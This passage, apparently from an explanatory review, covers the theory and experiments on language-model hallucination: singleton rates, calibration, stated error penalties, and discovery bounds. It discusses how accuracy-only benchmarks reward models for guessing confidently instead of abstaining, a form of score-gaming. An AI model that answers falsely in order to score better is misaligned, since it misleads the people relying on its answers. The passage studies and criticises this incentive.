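Another group of papers, including one by Suzuki and colleagues (2025), draws on computability theory, the study of what computer programs can and cannot do. Hallucination is inevitable in this sense if every program gets at least one of infinitely many inputs wrong. This implies little about how often users will see an error. A program that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many inputs, but hardly anyone would ask such a question. Suzuki and colleagues argue that these hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically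 negligible, and that they can't explain the practical problems of language models. The singleton rate, by contrast, gives an error rate on the kind of text people actually write.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

After pretraining a model on text, developers can give up calibration in further training, and the GPT-4 histograms suggest that they do. Kalai and colleagues write in *Nature* that models with this further training should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated. They attribute the errors that remain to the tests developers use to compare models.

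Most of these exams give one point for a correct answer and none for anything else. Suppose an exam covers all 100 birthdays. A model that gives the 60 dates it has learned and otherwise replies "I don't know" scores 60. A model that also guesses the other 40 scores 60.1 on average, with 39.9 false answers. Guessing always gives a higher expected score, because "I don't know" earns nothing while at least one of the possible answers has some chance of being right.

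Kalai and colleagues examined ten exams from influential leaderboards. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a scale from 1 to 10. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to replies that don't help the user and 5 or 6 to fair replies with factual errors, so a false answer can still score higher than "I don't know".

A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, shows how misleading accuracy can be:

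| Instructions | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Question only | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the models received only the question, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate when both models were instructed to guess, so its lower accuracy without that instruction didn't reflect less knowledge. Guessing raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9 points. Only about 9% of the extra answers were correct, so withholding them was justified.

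### A stated penalty for errors

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence target t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, and tell the model so in the question. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's best answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t.

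With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2, but the *Nature* article has the correct value. An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so the model should give it. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. In the birthday exam, the model that abstains on the 40 unknown people still scores 60, while the guessing model's score falls from 60.1 to about −60.

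Exams have long penalised wrong answers. Some Indian entrance exams do, and the American SAT used to. Hallucination researchers have also used such penalties, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues argue that a hidden penalty makes the results hard to interpret, since a model that rarely guesses does best under a high penalty and one that often guesses does best under a low penalty. If the question states the penalty, the same model can do well under any penalty by adjusting how often it answers. They also want to add stated penalties to the benchmarks that developers already care about, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh many benchmarks that reward guessing.

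### Behavioural calibration

Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if, for every stated target t, it answers when its chance of being right is above t and abstains when that chance is below t. An examiner can check this by comparing how often the model is right and wrong at different targets, without adding up the probabilities of all possible wordings of an answer.

Behavioural calibration is a different property from calibration of g, despite the name. The question-answering version of the spreading model has no calibration error, but it isn't behaviourally calibrated because it gives random dates for unknown people whatever the target. A model that gives the known dates and abstains on the rest behaves correctly for any target between 1/365 and 1, but its δ was 0.42 in the example where real text gives the date in 90% of replies.

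Behavioural calibration also differs from the accuracy of the confidence figures that a model reports. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, uses these figures to measure calibration error. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, report 0% confidence each time, and have a calibration error of zero. A model that answered every question correctly with 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error, yet it would be much more useful to people who ignore the confidence figures.

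A model can be behaviourally calibrated without having learned much. One that has learned nothing about birthdays can pass the test for any target above 1/365 by abstaining on every question, much as a forecaster can be calibrated by always repeating the yearly average. Knowledge still raises the exam score, because only correct answers earn points.

### Tests on four models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors on SimpleQA. The model answers each question twice and judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The table compares each model with and without this check. The first four columns of results are for questions that don't mention a penalty, and the last two are average scores when the question states a penalty equivalent to 1 point per error.

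| Model | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check | Score, no check | Score, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers by about 30 percentage points and its correct answers by 7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. With a stated penalty for wrong answers, the check improved every model's score.

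It also improved accuracy slightly when the question stated that errors carried no penalty, for example from 71% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. But in that case the researchers changed the procedure so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Stating the penalty is useful because it allows such adjustments.

The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but they still answered far too often to be behaviourally calibrated. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative average scores without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

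These tests changed only the instructions and procedures for finished models. None of the models received further training with the penalty, so the results don't show how much such training would reduce errors, or whether the improvement would carry over to questions that state no target. The tests do show that accuracy-based exams would discourage a developer from adopting one useful remedy. This supports the explanation that such exams caused the errors, but doesn't prove it.

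### Is a stated target realistic?

People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering, so exams without a stated penalty are closer to real use in this respect, as Kalai and colleagues concede. The right confidence target also depends on how much harm an error would do. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift. An exam could test whether a model judges the stakes correctly by itself, but the examiners would then have to agree on how harmful each error is. Stating a target avoids that disagreement, even if the number is arbitrary.

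Sorting answers into correct, wrong and "I don't know" is also too simple. A person unsure of a date might say "sometime in autumn", but an exam that accepts only exact dates gives no credit for that. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation but consider three categories better than just correct and wrong. They also doubt that models should always report a number, since users would not want to hear that a chatbot is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday.

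Web access won't eliminate the problem, since some questions will remain unanswerable. Kalai and colleagues argue on OpenAI's website that a model can still avoid hallucinations by abstaining. But if a search for a stranger's birthday finds nothing, an exam that marks answers only right or wrong still rewards a guess.

Abstaining still removes some correct answers, as it did with the consistency check. For Gemini 3 Pro on questions without a stated penalty, the check removed about 10 correct answers and 19 wrong ones per 100 questions, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a correct one.

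## Do experiments show errors rising with the share of facts seen once?

Errors rise with the share of facts seen once (the singleton rate) in small models trained on artificial records, where researchers can set that rate and check every statement a model generates. Miao and Kearns ran the main experiments and published the final version of their paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026. The evidence for large models trained on real text is less direct. Several studies show that these models recall rare facts badly, but poor recall does not establish that they generate false statements at the rate the theorem predicts.

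### Film records

The first experiments used bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. Miao and Kearns took 20,000 of the film records described earlier (actor, co-star, film, director, genre, year) and counted every other combination as false.

To vary the singleton rate, the researchers gave each record a number of copies drawn from a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are small and a few are very large. If the smallest possible draw is 1, the chance of a draw above x is x^(−γ), where the researchers choose γ. With γ = 1, about 200 of the 20,000 records get more than 100 copies, and with γ = 2 only about two do. They then drew the training statements at random from the enlarged collection. When γ is low, a few records dominate the sample, so few of the statements are singletons. Bell-shaped distributions of copies were less useful because they gave a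 much narrower range of singleton rates.

The generation error rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate (the share of facts seen once) rose from 0% to 100%. That is half as fast as it would rise in a perfectly calibrated model.

### Why a slope of one half fits the bound

The theorem's lower bound on the generation error rate is the singleton rate minus the calibration error. A generation error rate of 50% at a singleton rate of 100% is therefore consistent with the theorem if the calibration error is at least about 0.5. Miao and Kearns found that, before any intervention, calibration error rose with the singleton rate.

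A bigram model memorises part of its training data, which would explain the pattern. Many names of actors and films occur only once, and the training data contain only one continuation for each of these names. The model therefore often reproduces a whole training statement, and it gives seen statements more probability than they have in real text. Suppose a model gives unseen statements only half of the missing mass. Its generation error rate and its calibration error are then each about half the singleton rate, so they add up to about that rate. Both are about 10% at a singleton rate of 20%, 30% at 60%, and 50% at 100%.

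The bound is only a lower limit, so many other slopes would also fit it. The theorem must hold wherever its assumptions do, so these experiments test only whether an ordinary way of fitting a model leaves its calibration error small enough for the bound to matter, which depends on the model. When Das and Srivastava repeated the experiment with personal records instead of films, their models that used three or more preceding items as context rarely generated a record outside the training data. Such models are close to the memoriser, so they make few errors whatever the singleton rate is.

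The film experiment also has a confound, because some of the rise in errors may come from the bigram model's short context and not from missing facts. The model predicts the year from the genre alone, so it may attach one film's year to another film even if the training data repeat both films many times. Lowering γ reduces both the singleton rate and the number of films the model can mix up.

### Repeating statements in a bigram model

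Miao and Kearns next tried to raise calibration error without changing the singleton rate. They "upweighted" some training statements by adding one extra count to each step in them. The singleton rate stayed the same because they computed it from the original data.

The reported effect of repetition on errors differs between two passages. In one, repetition at first raises the generation error rate. In the other, repeating 312 of 5,000 statements (about 6%) significantly increased calibration error and in some cases halved the generation error rate, with the largest effect at high singleton rates.

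In a bigram model, the error rate can rise or fall as the share of facts seen once grows. Suppose two films share a genre but have different years, and a fraction x of the training statements concern the first film. The model starts a statement with the first film with probability x and, independently, ends it with that film's year with probability x, so it gets the year wrong with probability 2x(1 − x). If each film appears once, the error rate is 50%, and repeating one of them lowers it to 44%. Repeating the other as well raises it back to 50%.

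The size of the reported reduction is harder to explain, because repeating 312 of 5,000 statements raises their share of the data only from 6.2% to 11.7%, which seems too little to halve the whole model's errors. The published pseudocode doesn't make clear whether the extra counts are added to raw counts or to probabilities that already sum to one. If they are added to probabilities, the 312 extra counts would far outweigh the original probabilities, and 99.7% of generated statements would begin like one of the repeated ones. A halving would then be unsurprising, but the intervention would be much stronger than repeating 6% of the data. The experiments on neural networks are better evidence about repetition.

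### Ten thousand biographies

Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four existing language models, meaning they trained them further on new text. Two were versions of T5, which processes its input in both directions before generating text. The other two were versions of GPT-2, which processes and generates text only from left to right.

The text consisted of 10,000 artificial biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job and employer. The researchers drew each attribute from a list, and the lists ranged in length from 174 majors to 100,000 names. Every biography used sentence patterns chosen at random from four variants. The training sets had singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on sets with lower singleton rates learned faster, generated fewer falsehoods and recalled facts more accurately.

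This set-up is closer to practice than the one using film records, because the models write sentences and training minimises log loss. However, every training set had the same number of texts, so a lower singleton rate also meant fewer people to learn about.

The highest singleton rates are also too high to expect from independent draws over 10,000 biographies. In 10,000 such draws, a biography is most likely to appear exactly once if its probability is 1/10,000, and that chance is only 37%. With 10,000 different biographies, the expected singleton rate therefore can't exceed 37%. A rate of 99.8% requires a larger pool of biographies or a different way of sampling. If a training set contained nearly all of the 10,000 biographies once each, almost nothing would be missing, and the singleton rate would no longer estimate the missing mass. The trend across the whole range therefore supports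 the theorem less strongly than it appears to. The repetition experiments used rates of 15.5%, 27.65% and 31.4%, which independent draws can produce.

### Repetition early and late in training

In the main repetition experiment, T5-Small trained normally for the first two-thirds of the run on data with a singleton rate of 27.65%. The researchers then repeated 5% of the biographies (500) ten times each. If the rest appeared once each, the repeated biographies made up 5,000 of every 14,500 texts, or about a third.

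The generation error rate fell by roughly 40%, while calibration error rose and stayed high. The theorem allows this trade-off. Miao and Kearns suggest that the model became overconfident about the repeated biographies and so generated fewer statements it was uncertain about. In the previous section's terms, its innovation rate fell.

The same timing had the opposite effect on GPT-2:

| Model | Repetition late in training | Repetition early in training | Both |
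|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Fewer false statements | Little change | Little change |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | More false statements | 8–10% fewer | Little change |

The theorem allows errors to increase. A higher calibration error lowers the minimum error rate, but a model can still err more often than that minimum, as the model with one fixed guess per unknown person showed. Miao and Kearns attribute the difference to the way the two kinds of model process text. This explanation is a guess, because T5 and GPT-2 also differ in their original training data and training task, and four models are too few to separate these causes.

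They found that repeating 15% of the examples five times late in training gave T5-Small the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. Some other settings reduced errors by up to 62%, but used 2.5 times the usual compute. They also warn that a model may start to produce the repeated facts where they don't belong.

Miao and Kearns chose the repeated biographies at random. They expect that repeating only singletons would work better, but they haven't tested this. The theory gives no general reason to expect it, since moving probability from a false statement to any true one lowers the generation error rate by the same amount. Repeating singletons could still help if the model had failed to learn them the first time.

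### Free generation and recall

Miao and Kearns measured two kinds of error. The generation error rate is the share of biographies that are false when the model writes them unprompted. Recall error is how often the model's most likely completion is wrong when it is given the start of a sentence, such as a person's name followed by "'s birthday is". They stress that one rate can't be worked out from the other, and that a model can have a low recall error and a high generation error rate, or the reverse.

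The reason is that the probability of a statement has two factors:

g(person, date) = g(person) × g(date, given the person)

The error rate in free generation depends on how often the model writes about unknown people and how often it gets their birthdays wrong, while the error rate in recall depends only on the second factor. If the spreading model of the hundred birthdays gives the 40 unknown people a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.4, its generation error rate falls from 39.9% to 10% because it writes about them less often. But if someone asks for Ben's birthday and it wasn't in the training data, the chance of a correct date is still 1 in 365.

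This explains how repetition could cut T5-Small's false statements by about 40% while leaving its recall almost unchanged. It also limits the result's practical value, because users can ask about obscure people even if the model avoids them when writing freely.

Repetition left the model somewhat less accurate at recall than ordinary training did. Miao and Kearns conclude that repetition doesn't compromise accuracy, since recall error returned to about its earlier level afterwards. But without the repetition, recall error kept falling slowly.

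Prediction error splits in the same way. Reducing the unknown people's share from 0.4 to 0.1 adds 0.31 nats of calibration loss, because the model now predicts the wrong mix of people. Grouping loss stays at 2.36 nats because the model still hasn't learned the dates.

### A substitute for calibration error

Miao and Kearns prove a version of the lower bound for when p is unknown. It replaces calibration error with an empirical KL divergence computed from the training data and the model. They report this divergence for each probability bin, as they do for calibration error.

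Pinsker's inequality shows why a KL divergence can play this role. Let KL_bins be the divergence between the bins' total probabilities in real text and their totals in the model's output. The generative calibration error is at most √(KL_bins/2), so

generation error rate ≥ singleton rate − √(KL_bins/2) − allowances for chance and for the width of the bins

With a singleton rate of 27.65%, the right-hand side can be positive only if KL_bins is below 0.153 nats.

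The divergence has to be computed over bins, because a divergence computed statement by statement is the whole prediction error, including the grouping loss. For the spreading model, the statement-by-statement divergence is 2.36 nats, and √(2.36/2) is 1.09, so the bound would be negative and therefore useless, even though the model's calibration error is zero.

Divergence from the training data has another weakness, which is that it is zero for the memoriser, whose calibration error on fresh text is 0.4. A small divergence is therefore evidence for a floor only if the model has not memorised its training texts. When the researchers repeated biographies in the experiments, the divergence and the calibration error rose together, so the divergence at least changed in the right direction there.

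### Rare facts in real text

For large models, researchers have mostly tested how recall of a fact varies with how often the fact occurs in the training data. The best-known study is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022). For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and over 55% when there were about 10,000.

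Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. People given the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a selection of questions. Accuracy on those questions dropped sharply where there had been many documents and barely changed where there had been few. This is good evidence that the number of documents affects recall.

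The counts are rough. In a manual check of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of ten may therefore include only about three documents that state the answer.

More importantly, the study and the theorem concern different causes of error. The floor comes from facts absent from the training data, whereas Kandpal and colleagues discarded every question with no relevant documents, because a count of zero was probably a software error. Their lowest group covers facts with one to ten documents, so it doesn't isolate singletons either. The study does show that models fail to recall many facts in their training data, which can push their error rate above the floor.

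Later studies have improved the counting without measuring a singleton rate:

- *LMEnt* (2025) counts mentions of people, places and things even when the wording varies, and records which facts a model learns and forgets at each stage of training.
- *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts sentences that mention both parts of a fact, and then trains several models on the same text, so the researchers can estimate how often each model has met the fact.
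- *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates how often a subject occurs from how often a particular name for it occurs. For one family of models, the researchers counted in a random 10% of the documents. A fact found in a single document has a 90% chance of being missing from such a sample, so the method can't identify singletons.
- *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) finds that a few of 215 countries and territories account for a large share of the mentions in an open model's training data, with a long tail of rarer ones. However, text can mention a country millions of times and still state some fact about it only once.

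Measuring a singleton rate requires counting all the facts in the training data, but the studies of recall start from a list of questions or known facts, usually chosen because people might want to know the answers. Such a list will contain few facts like what someone ate for lunch or a private person's birthday, which are the most likely to be singletons.

### How a network learns a fact

The theory treats a fact as known once it has appeared in the training data, but neural networks often need to see it more than once. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter network on artificial biographies. Each person's attributes were random, so the network couldn't infer them from anything else. The researchers tested it on sentence patterns it had not seen for that person, so it couldn't simply copy a training text.

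The network first learned how common each attribute was in the whole population. Its performance then stayed level for a long time before it began to learn facts about individuals. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. One explanation from Zucchet and colleagues is that a network must see several biographies of the same person to learn that the attributes belong to that person. They also found that the network develops its mechanism for looking up a person by name during the plateau. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, which may partly explain why T5 learned faster from data with few singletons.

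If a model can't learn a fact from one appearance, the singleton rate understates its errors. In the example with 91 birthday texts, the data mention 60 of the 100 people, 37 of them only once. A model that remembers only the other 23 people's birthdays will not have learned the birthday in 77% of new texts. If it guesses in those cases and is otherwise calibrated, it is wrong about 77% of the time, while the singleton rate is 41%. This is consistent with the theorem, but the singleton rate would be a poor prediction of such a model's error rate.

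Zucchet and colleagues also tested the network on people who were absent from the training data. The best prediction for them is the overall frequency of each attribute, which is what the spreading model would give. The network matched this during the plateau. As soon as it began to learn about individuals, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about these unseen people, though with less confidence than about people in the training data. It had moved from the spreading model towards the model with one fixed guess per unknown person, which has a high calibration error and makes as many false statements as the spreading model. So training on text can produce miscalibration without reducing errors.

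If training continues for too long, recall can also fall even while log loss improves or holds steady. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a model with about a billion parameters trained on the same documents 100 times. Its perplexity fell and then levelled off, but its factual recall peaked between the third and fifth pass and then collapsed. The strongest predictor of whether models learned and kept updated facts about the documents' subjects was how often those subjects had occurred in the original training data.

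### What nobody has measured together

The theorem relates three quantities, and most experiments measure only one or two of them:

| Study | Frequency in training data | Error | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Kearns | Singleton rate | False statements generated, and recall | Calibration error over statements |
| Zucchet and colleagues | Number of people and how unequally they appear | Recall | Confidence about people not in the data |
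| Kandpal and colleagues | Documents per fact | Recall | None |
| Uzunoglu and colleagues | Singleton rate of the fine-tuning data | Wrong answers to scientific tasks | Expected calibration error |

Nobody has measured the singleton rate, the calibration error over statements and the generation error rate together in one large pretrained model. Uzunoglu and colleagues come closest with a 20-billion-parameter model, but they calculated the singleton rate only for the fine-tuning data, not for the much larger pretraining data. They also measured expected calibration error rather than calibration error over statements.

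One obstacle is that companies rarely release the training data of commercial models, as Das and Srivastava point out. Open models avoid this, but counting how often a fact appears would still mean recognising it in different words across billions of documents. Until someone does this, we can't tell how much of a large model's error on obscure people's birthdays comes from dates missing from its training data, and how much from dates that appeared there once but that the model failed to learn.

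## What happens when unseen facts can be partly guessed?

In the examples so far, birthdays fall on random days, so the training data contain no clue to the birthday of someone who doesn't appear in them. Many real facts are less arbitrary. Someone who knows a man's habits can often guess what he had for lunch, and a chemist can tell which untested compounds are plausible. Regularity rules out such clues, because it requires every unseen statement to have the same chance of being true. With clues, some of a model's unseen statements can be true, so its generation error rate can fall below the singleton rate without loss of calibration.

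### Predictable eaters

Kalai and Vempala allow for mild clues by introducing a factor r. No unseen statement's chance of being true may exceed r times the average for unseen statements, and the same limit applies to its expected frequency in real text. Strict regularity is the case r = 1. The bound then becomes

generation error rate ≥ singleton rate − calibration error − 3re^(−s)/η − √(6 ln(6/η)/n)

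For facts with one correct answer each, r grows as the training data cover more of them, because each known answer rules out its alternatives and so lowers the average chance. For the hundred birthdays, with 40% of the people unseen, r is 1/0.4 = 2.5. In Kalai and Vempala's example of people who each eat one random lunch a day, r is largest when the training data cover every lunch but one, and it then equals the number of people times the number of days.

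The table shows how the 99%-confidence floor falls as r grows, for a perfectly calibrated model with a singleton rate of 50%, a million training texts and a million falsehoods per truth.

| r | Floor on the generation error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49.3% |
| 10 | 49.1% |
| 100 | 46.4% |
| 1,000 | 19.4% |
| 10,000 | below 0 |

One predictable person is enough to make this bound useless. If a man eats the same sandwich at the same restaurant on nine days out of ten, the statement that he did so on a day missing from the training data has a 90% chance of being true. The average unseen statement has a chance of at most about one in a million, so r is at least 900,000, even if everyone else in the city eats at random.

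The effect on a model's actual error rate is much smaller. The expected share of truths in its unseen output is the average of each statement's chance of being true, weighted by how often the model generates that statement. The proof replaces this average with the highest chance of any statement. If 1% of the unseen lunches a model describes are those of predictable eaters, and it gets 90% of those right, only about 0.9% of its unseen output is true. Kalai and Vempala, who leave predictable eaters off their list of statements, say that a model might make fewer errors if there were many such people, because it could learn their habits.

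Das and Srivastava also extend their bounds to the relaxed condition. One version guarantees an error rate of at least the innovation rate divided by M + 1, where M is the largest possible number of true statements. In that version, r lowers the confidence from 1 − M/|U| to 1 − rM/|U| but doesn't change the floor on the error rate. For the hundred birthdays with r = 2.5, the confidence is 99.3%, but the floor is only 0.4%.

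### When clues leave two possible dates

Suppose other text in the training data narrows each of the 40 missing birthdays to two equally likely dates. This leaves 80 plausible unseen statements, 40 of them true. A model that uses the clues gives each of the 80 a probability of 0.4/80 = 0.005, which is also their average frequency in real text, so the model is perfectly calibrated. The spreading model, which ignores the clues, is also perfectly calibrated.

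| Model | Calibration error | Prediction error (nats) | Unseen truths generated | Falsehoods generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading model | 0 | 2.36 | 0.1% | 39.9% |
| Model that uses the clues | 0 | 0.28 | 20% | 20% |
| Memoriser | 0.4 | infinite | 0% | 0% |

The missing mass is 0.4 in every row. Using the clues halves the number of falsehoods and reduces the prediction error from 0.4 × ln 365 to 0.4 × ln 2. The calibration error is zero with or without the clues, as it was for the model that had not learned to add.

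### The ratio of discoveries to falsehoods

Uzunoglu and colleagues build a theory of scientific discovery on cases like this. They define a discovery as a true statement that is absent from the training data, and divide unseen statements into two groups. The "frontier" contains plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. All other unseen statements are still regular and almost always false.

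Let g(C) be the probability that the model gives to the frontier, C. The expected probability of generating a discovery there is the sum of g(y) × (chance that y is true) over the frontier. Every chance is between α and β, so the sum is γ × g(C) for some γ between α and β. The rest of g(C) goes to falsehoods, so

expected discoveries / expected falsehoods = γ/(1 − γ)

which is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). When α and β are both one half, as with the two possible dates, a model makes one false statement for every discovery. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, it makes between one and nine. Raising α and β improves the ratio but restricts the frontier to statements that the data have nearly settled, which Uzunoglu and colleagues compare to incremental science.

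The ratio covers only the frontier. Let ρ be the share of a model's unseen output that falls outside the frontier, which the researchers call leakage. If γ and ρ are both one half, only a quarter of the unseen output is true, so the model produces three falsehoods per discovery. The spreading model in the table has a leakage of 99.5%.

The same reasoning gives a revised lower bound on the expected generation error rate. If no unseen statement has a probability above β of being true, the bound is (1 − β) times the innovation rate. With β = ½ and an innovation rate of 0.4, the bound is 20%, which equals the error rate of the model that uses the clues.

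### How much can a model discover?

Uzunoglu and colleagues also prove an upper and a lower bound on expected discovery:

expected discovery ≤ β × (singleton rate + calibration error + √(3 ln(3/η)/n))

expected discovery ≥ α(1 − ρ) × (singleton rate − calibration error − 3e^(−s)/η − √(6 ln(6/η)/n))

For the upper bound, at most a share β of the model's frontier output is true on average. By the definition of calibration error, the total frontier output can exceed the frontier's averaged probability in real text by at most the calibration error. That averaged probability can't exceed the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates. The lower bound follows the 2024 proof until it shows that a calibrated model must generate unseen statements, then multiplies the result by the share of those statements that falls on the frontier and by the lowest chance that a frontier statement is true.

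Both bounds assume that no frontier statement shares a level set or bin with a seen statement. A real model could violate this assumption by giving a very plausible new formula the same probability as a rare one from its training data.

Calibration error lowers the lower bound and raises the upper bound. The theory therefore predicts that the singleton rate will limit a miscalibrated model's discoveries less tightly, but not that the model will discover less. Even without calibration error, the bounds can be far apart. For α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the upper bound is ten times the lower bound. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are hard to estimate, so their experiments test the direction of the effect rather than the numerical bounds.

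### Chemical formulas and DNA edits

The experiments used two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials task, a model received a list of chemical elements, some desired properties and a crystal's geometry with the atoms' identities removed, and had to name the exact formula. The training examples came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test formulas first appeared in a September 2025 copy. In the gene-regulation task, the model received a sequence of 200 DNA bases and had to find the single edit that would change the sequence's activity in three types of human cell by specified amounts.

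The researchers built training sets with singleton rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They first trained the models to answer directly, on 10,000 examples for materials or 20,000 for DNA, and then on 4,000 more examples that included reasoning written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. These sizes were the same at every singleton rate.

Discovery rose with the singleton rate in both tasks, for both models and after both stages. The table gives the share of test materials for which gpt-oss-20b, after the second stage, found the exact formula in at least one of 16 attempts.

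| Input | Singleton rate 0 | Singleton rate 0.5 | Singleton rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With crystal geometry | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without crystal geometry | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

Most of the increase came in the upper half of the range. The difference between rates of 0 and 0.5 is about the size of its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The model also used the information it received, since at a singleton rate of 1 its success fell from 27.8% to 13.9% when it saw only the list of elements.

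The theory predicts that falsehoods rise along with discoveries, and both rose when the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on formulas they had held back from the 2024 database. On prompts from the training set, where a correct answer can't count as a discovery, all the additional unseen output was false.

On the 2025 materials, however, falsehoods fell as discoveries rose. Between 98% and 99% of the model's output was unseen at every singleton rate, so the unseen share could hardly grow. Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute this to a change in the distribution. The mix of elements differed from the training data about 13 times as much in the 2025 materials as in the held-back 2024 materials, and 72.3% of the 2025 materials had combinations of elements absent from the training data.

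That explains why the theory need not apply to the 2025 materials, but not why discovery increased there. The model didn't generate more unseen formulas, so it must have guessed better. The researchers used wrong formulas that appeared only once in 16 attempts to estimate leakage, and found that the estimate didn't change significantly with the singleton rate. If that estimate is right, the model became better at choosing among plausible candidates, which the missing mass doesn't account for.

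### Repeated training

To change calibration error without changing the singleton rate, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on the same second-stage materials for three or five epochs (complete passes through the data) instead of one. Calibration error stayed roughly constant across singleton rates with one epoch. With three or five, it rose with the singleton rate, and the relation between singleton rate and discovery disappeared. The extra epochs led to more discoveries at low singleton rates, but a single epoch led to the most at high ones.

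This fits the lower bound, which stops rising if calibration error grows as fast as the singleton rate. But extra epochs also make a model memorise more, so memorisation, rather than calibration error, may cause the loss of discoveries.

The researchers measured expected calibration error in ten bins. They took a model's confidence in a formula to be the share of 16 replies to the same prompt that gave that formula. In one test at a singleton rate of 1, the 16 replies contained 13.67 different formulas on average, so most formulas appeared only once and received a confidence of 1/16, or about 6%, even if their true probability was far lower. The measure can show a large change between training runs, but we can't use it in the bounds, which use the calibration error over statements.

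### Is this the singleton rate in the theorem?

The singleton rate in the theorem is based on statements that appear once in the training set. In the materials task, Uzunoglu and colleagues instead count chemical systems, the sets of elements that materials contain. If a training set consists of FeO, Fe₂O₃ and Fe₃O₄, once each, its singleton rate is 0 by their count, because all three belong to the iron–oxygen system. Counting formulas would give a rate of 1.

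They also selected examples to reach each target rate, but the Good–Turing estimate requires independent draws from a fixed distribution. If all formulas in the database are equally common, any 10,000 different formulas leave the same share of the database unseen. The missing mass for formulas is then the same at every singleton rate, and only the missing mass for chemical systems changes.

For DNA, a sequence counts as a singleton if no other training sequence overlaps it by more than 150 bases. Maurer (2022), in *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, proves a version of the Good–Turing estimate for this kind of count. Given n independent draws, the probability that a new example will be far from everything seen is approximately the share of draws that are not close to any other draw. The typical error is at most √(7/n), or about 0.02 for 20,000 sequences. The probability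 that a new example will be unseen can be higher, because a new sequence can still overlap heavily with a known one.

Maurer also notes that closeness, unlike identity, doesn't sort examples into separate groups. For example, if three 200-base sequences come from the same stretch of DNA, each starting 40 bases after the previous one, the middle sequence shares 160 bases with each of the others, but the first and third share only 120. Under the 150-base rule, the middle sequence matches both of the others, but they don't match each other, so the rule can't be used to decide which sequences state the same fact.

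To test whether the singleton rate merely reflects how varied the training data are, the researchers built sets of 10,000 examples that always contained 5,000 chemical systems, with singleton rates from 0 to 0.4. Discovery still rose with the singleton rate. However, the systems that weren't singletons also had more examples each. At a rate of 0, every system had two examples, while at 0.4, 1,000 systems had six each. The model may have learned something useful from seeing several materials made of the same elements.

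Another test mixed the materials examples with DNA examples and varied only the singleton rate of the DNA. Discovery of materials generally increased with that rate, though not steadily. The theorem can't explain this increase, because the number of DNA sequences that appear once can't be used to estimate how many chemical formulas are missing. The experiments are good evidence that less repetitive training data can help a model find new answers, but only weak evidence that the missing mass is the reason.

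### False statements in the training text

Kalai and Vempala's theorem makes other idealised assumptions besides regularity, including that all training text is true. They write that they could drop this assumption without changing the results, but they don't give the modified proof. The main steps still work, because a calibrated model must still generate unseen statements, and nearly all of those are false. But the sparsity assumption must then cover every statement that occurs in real text, true or false.

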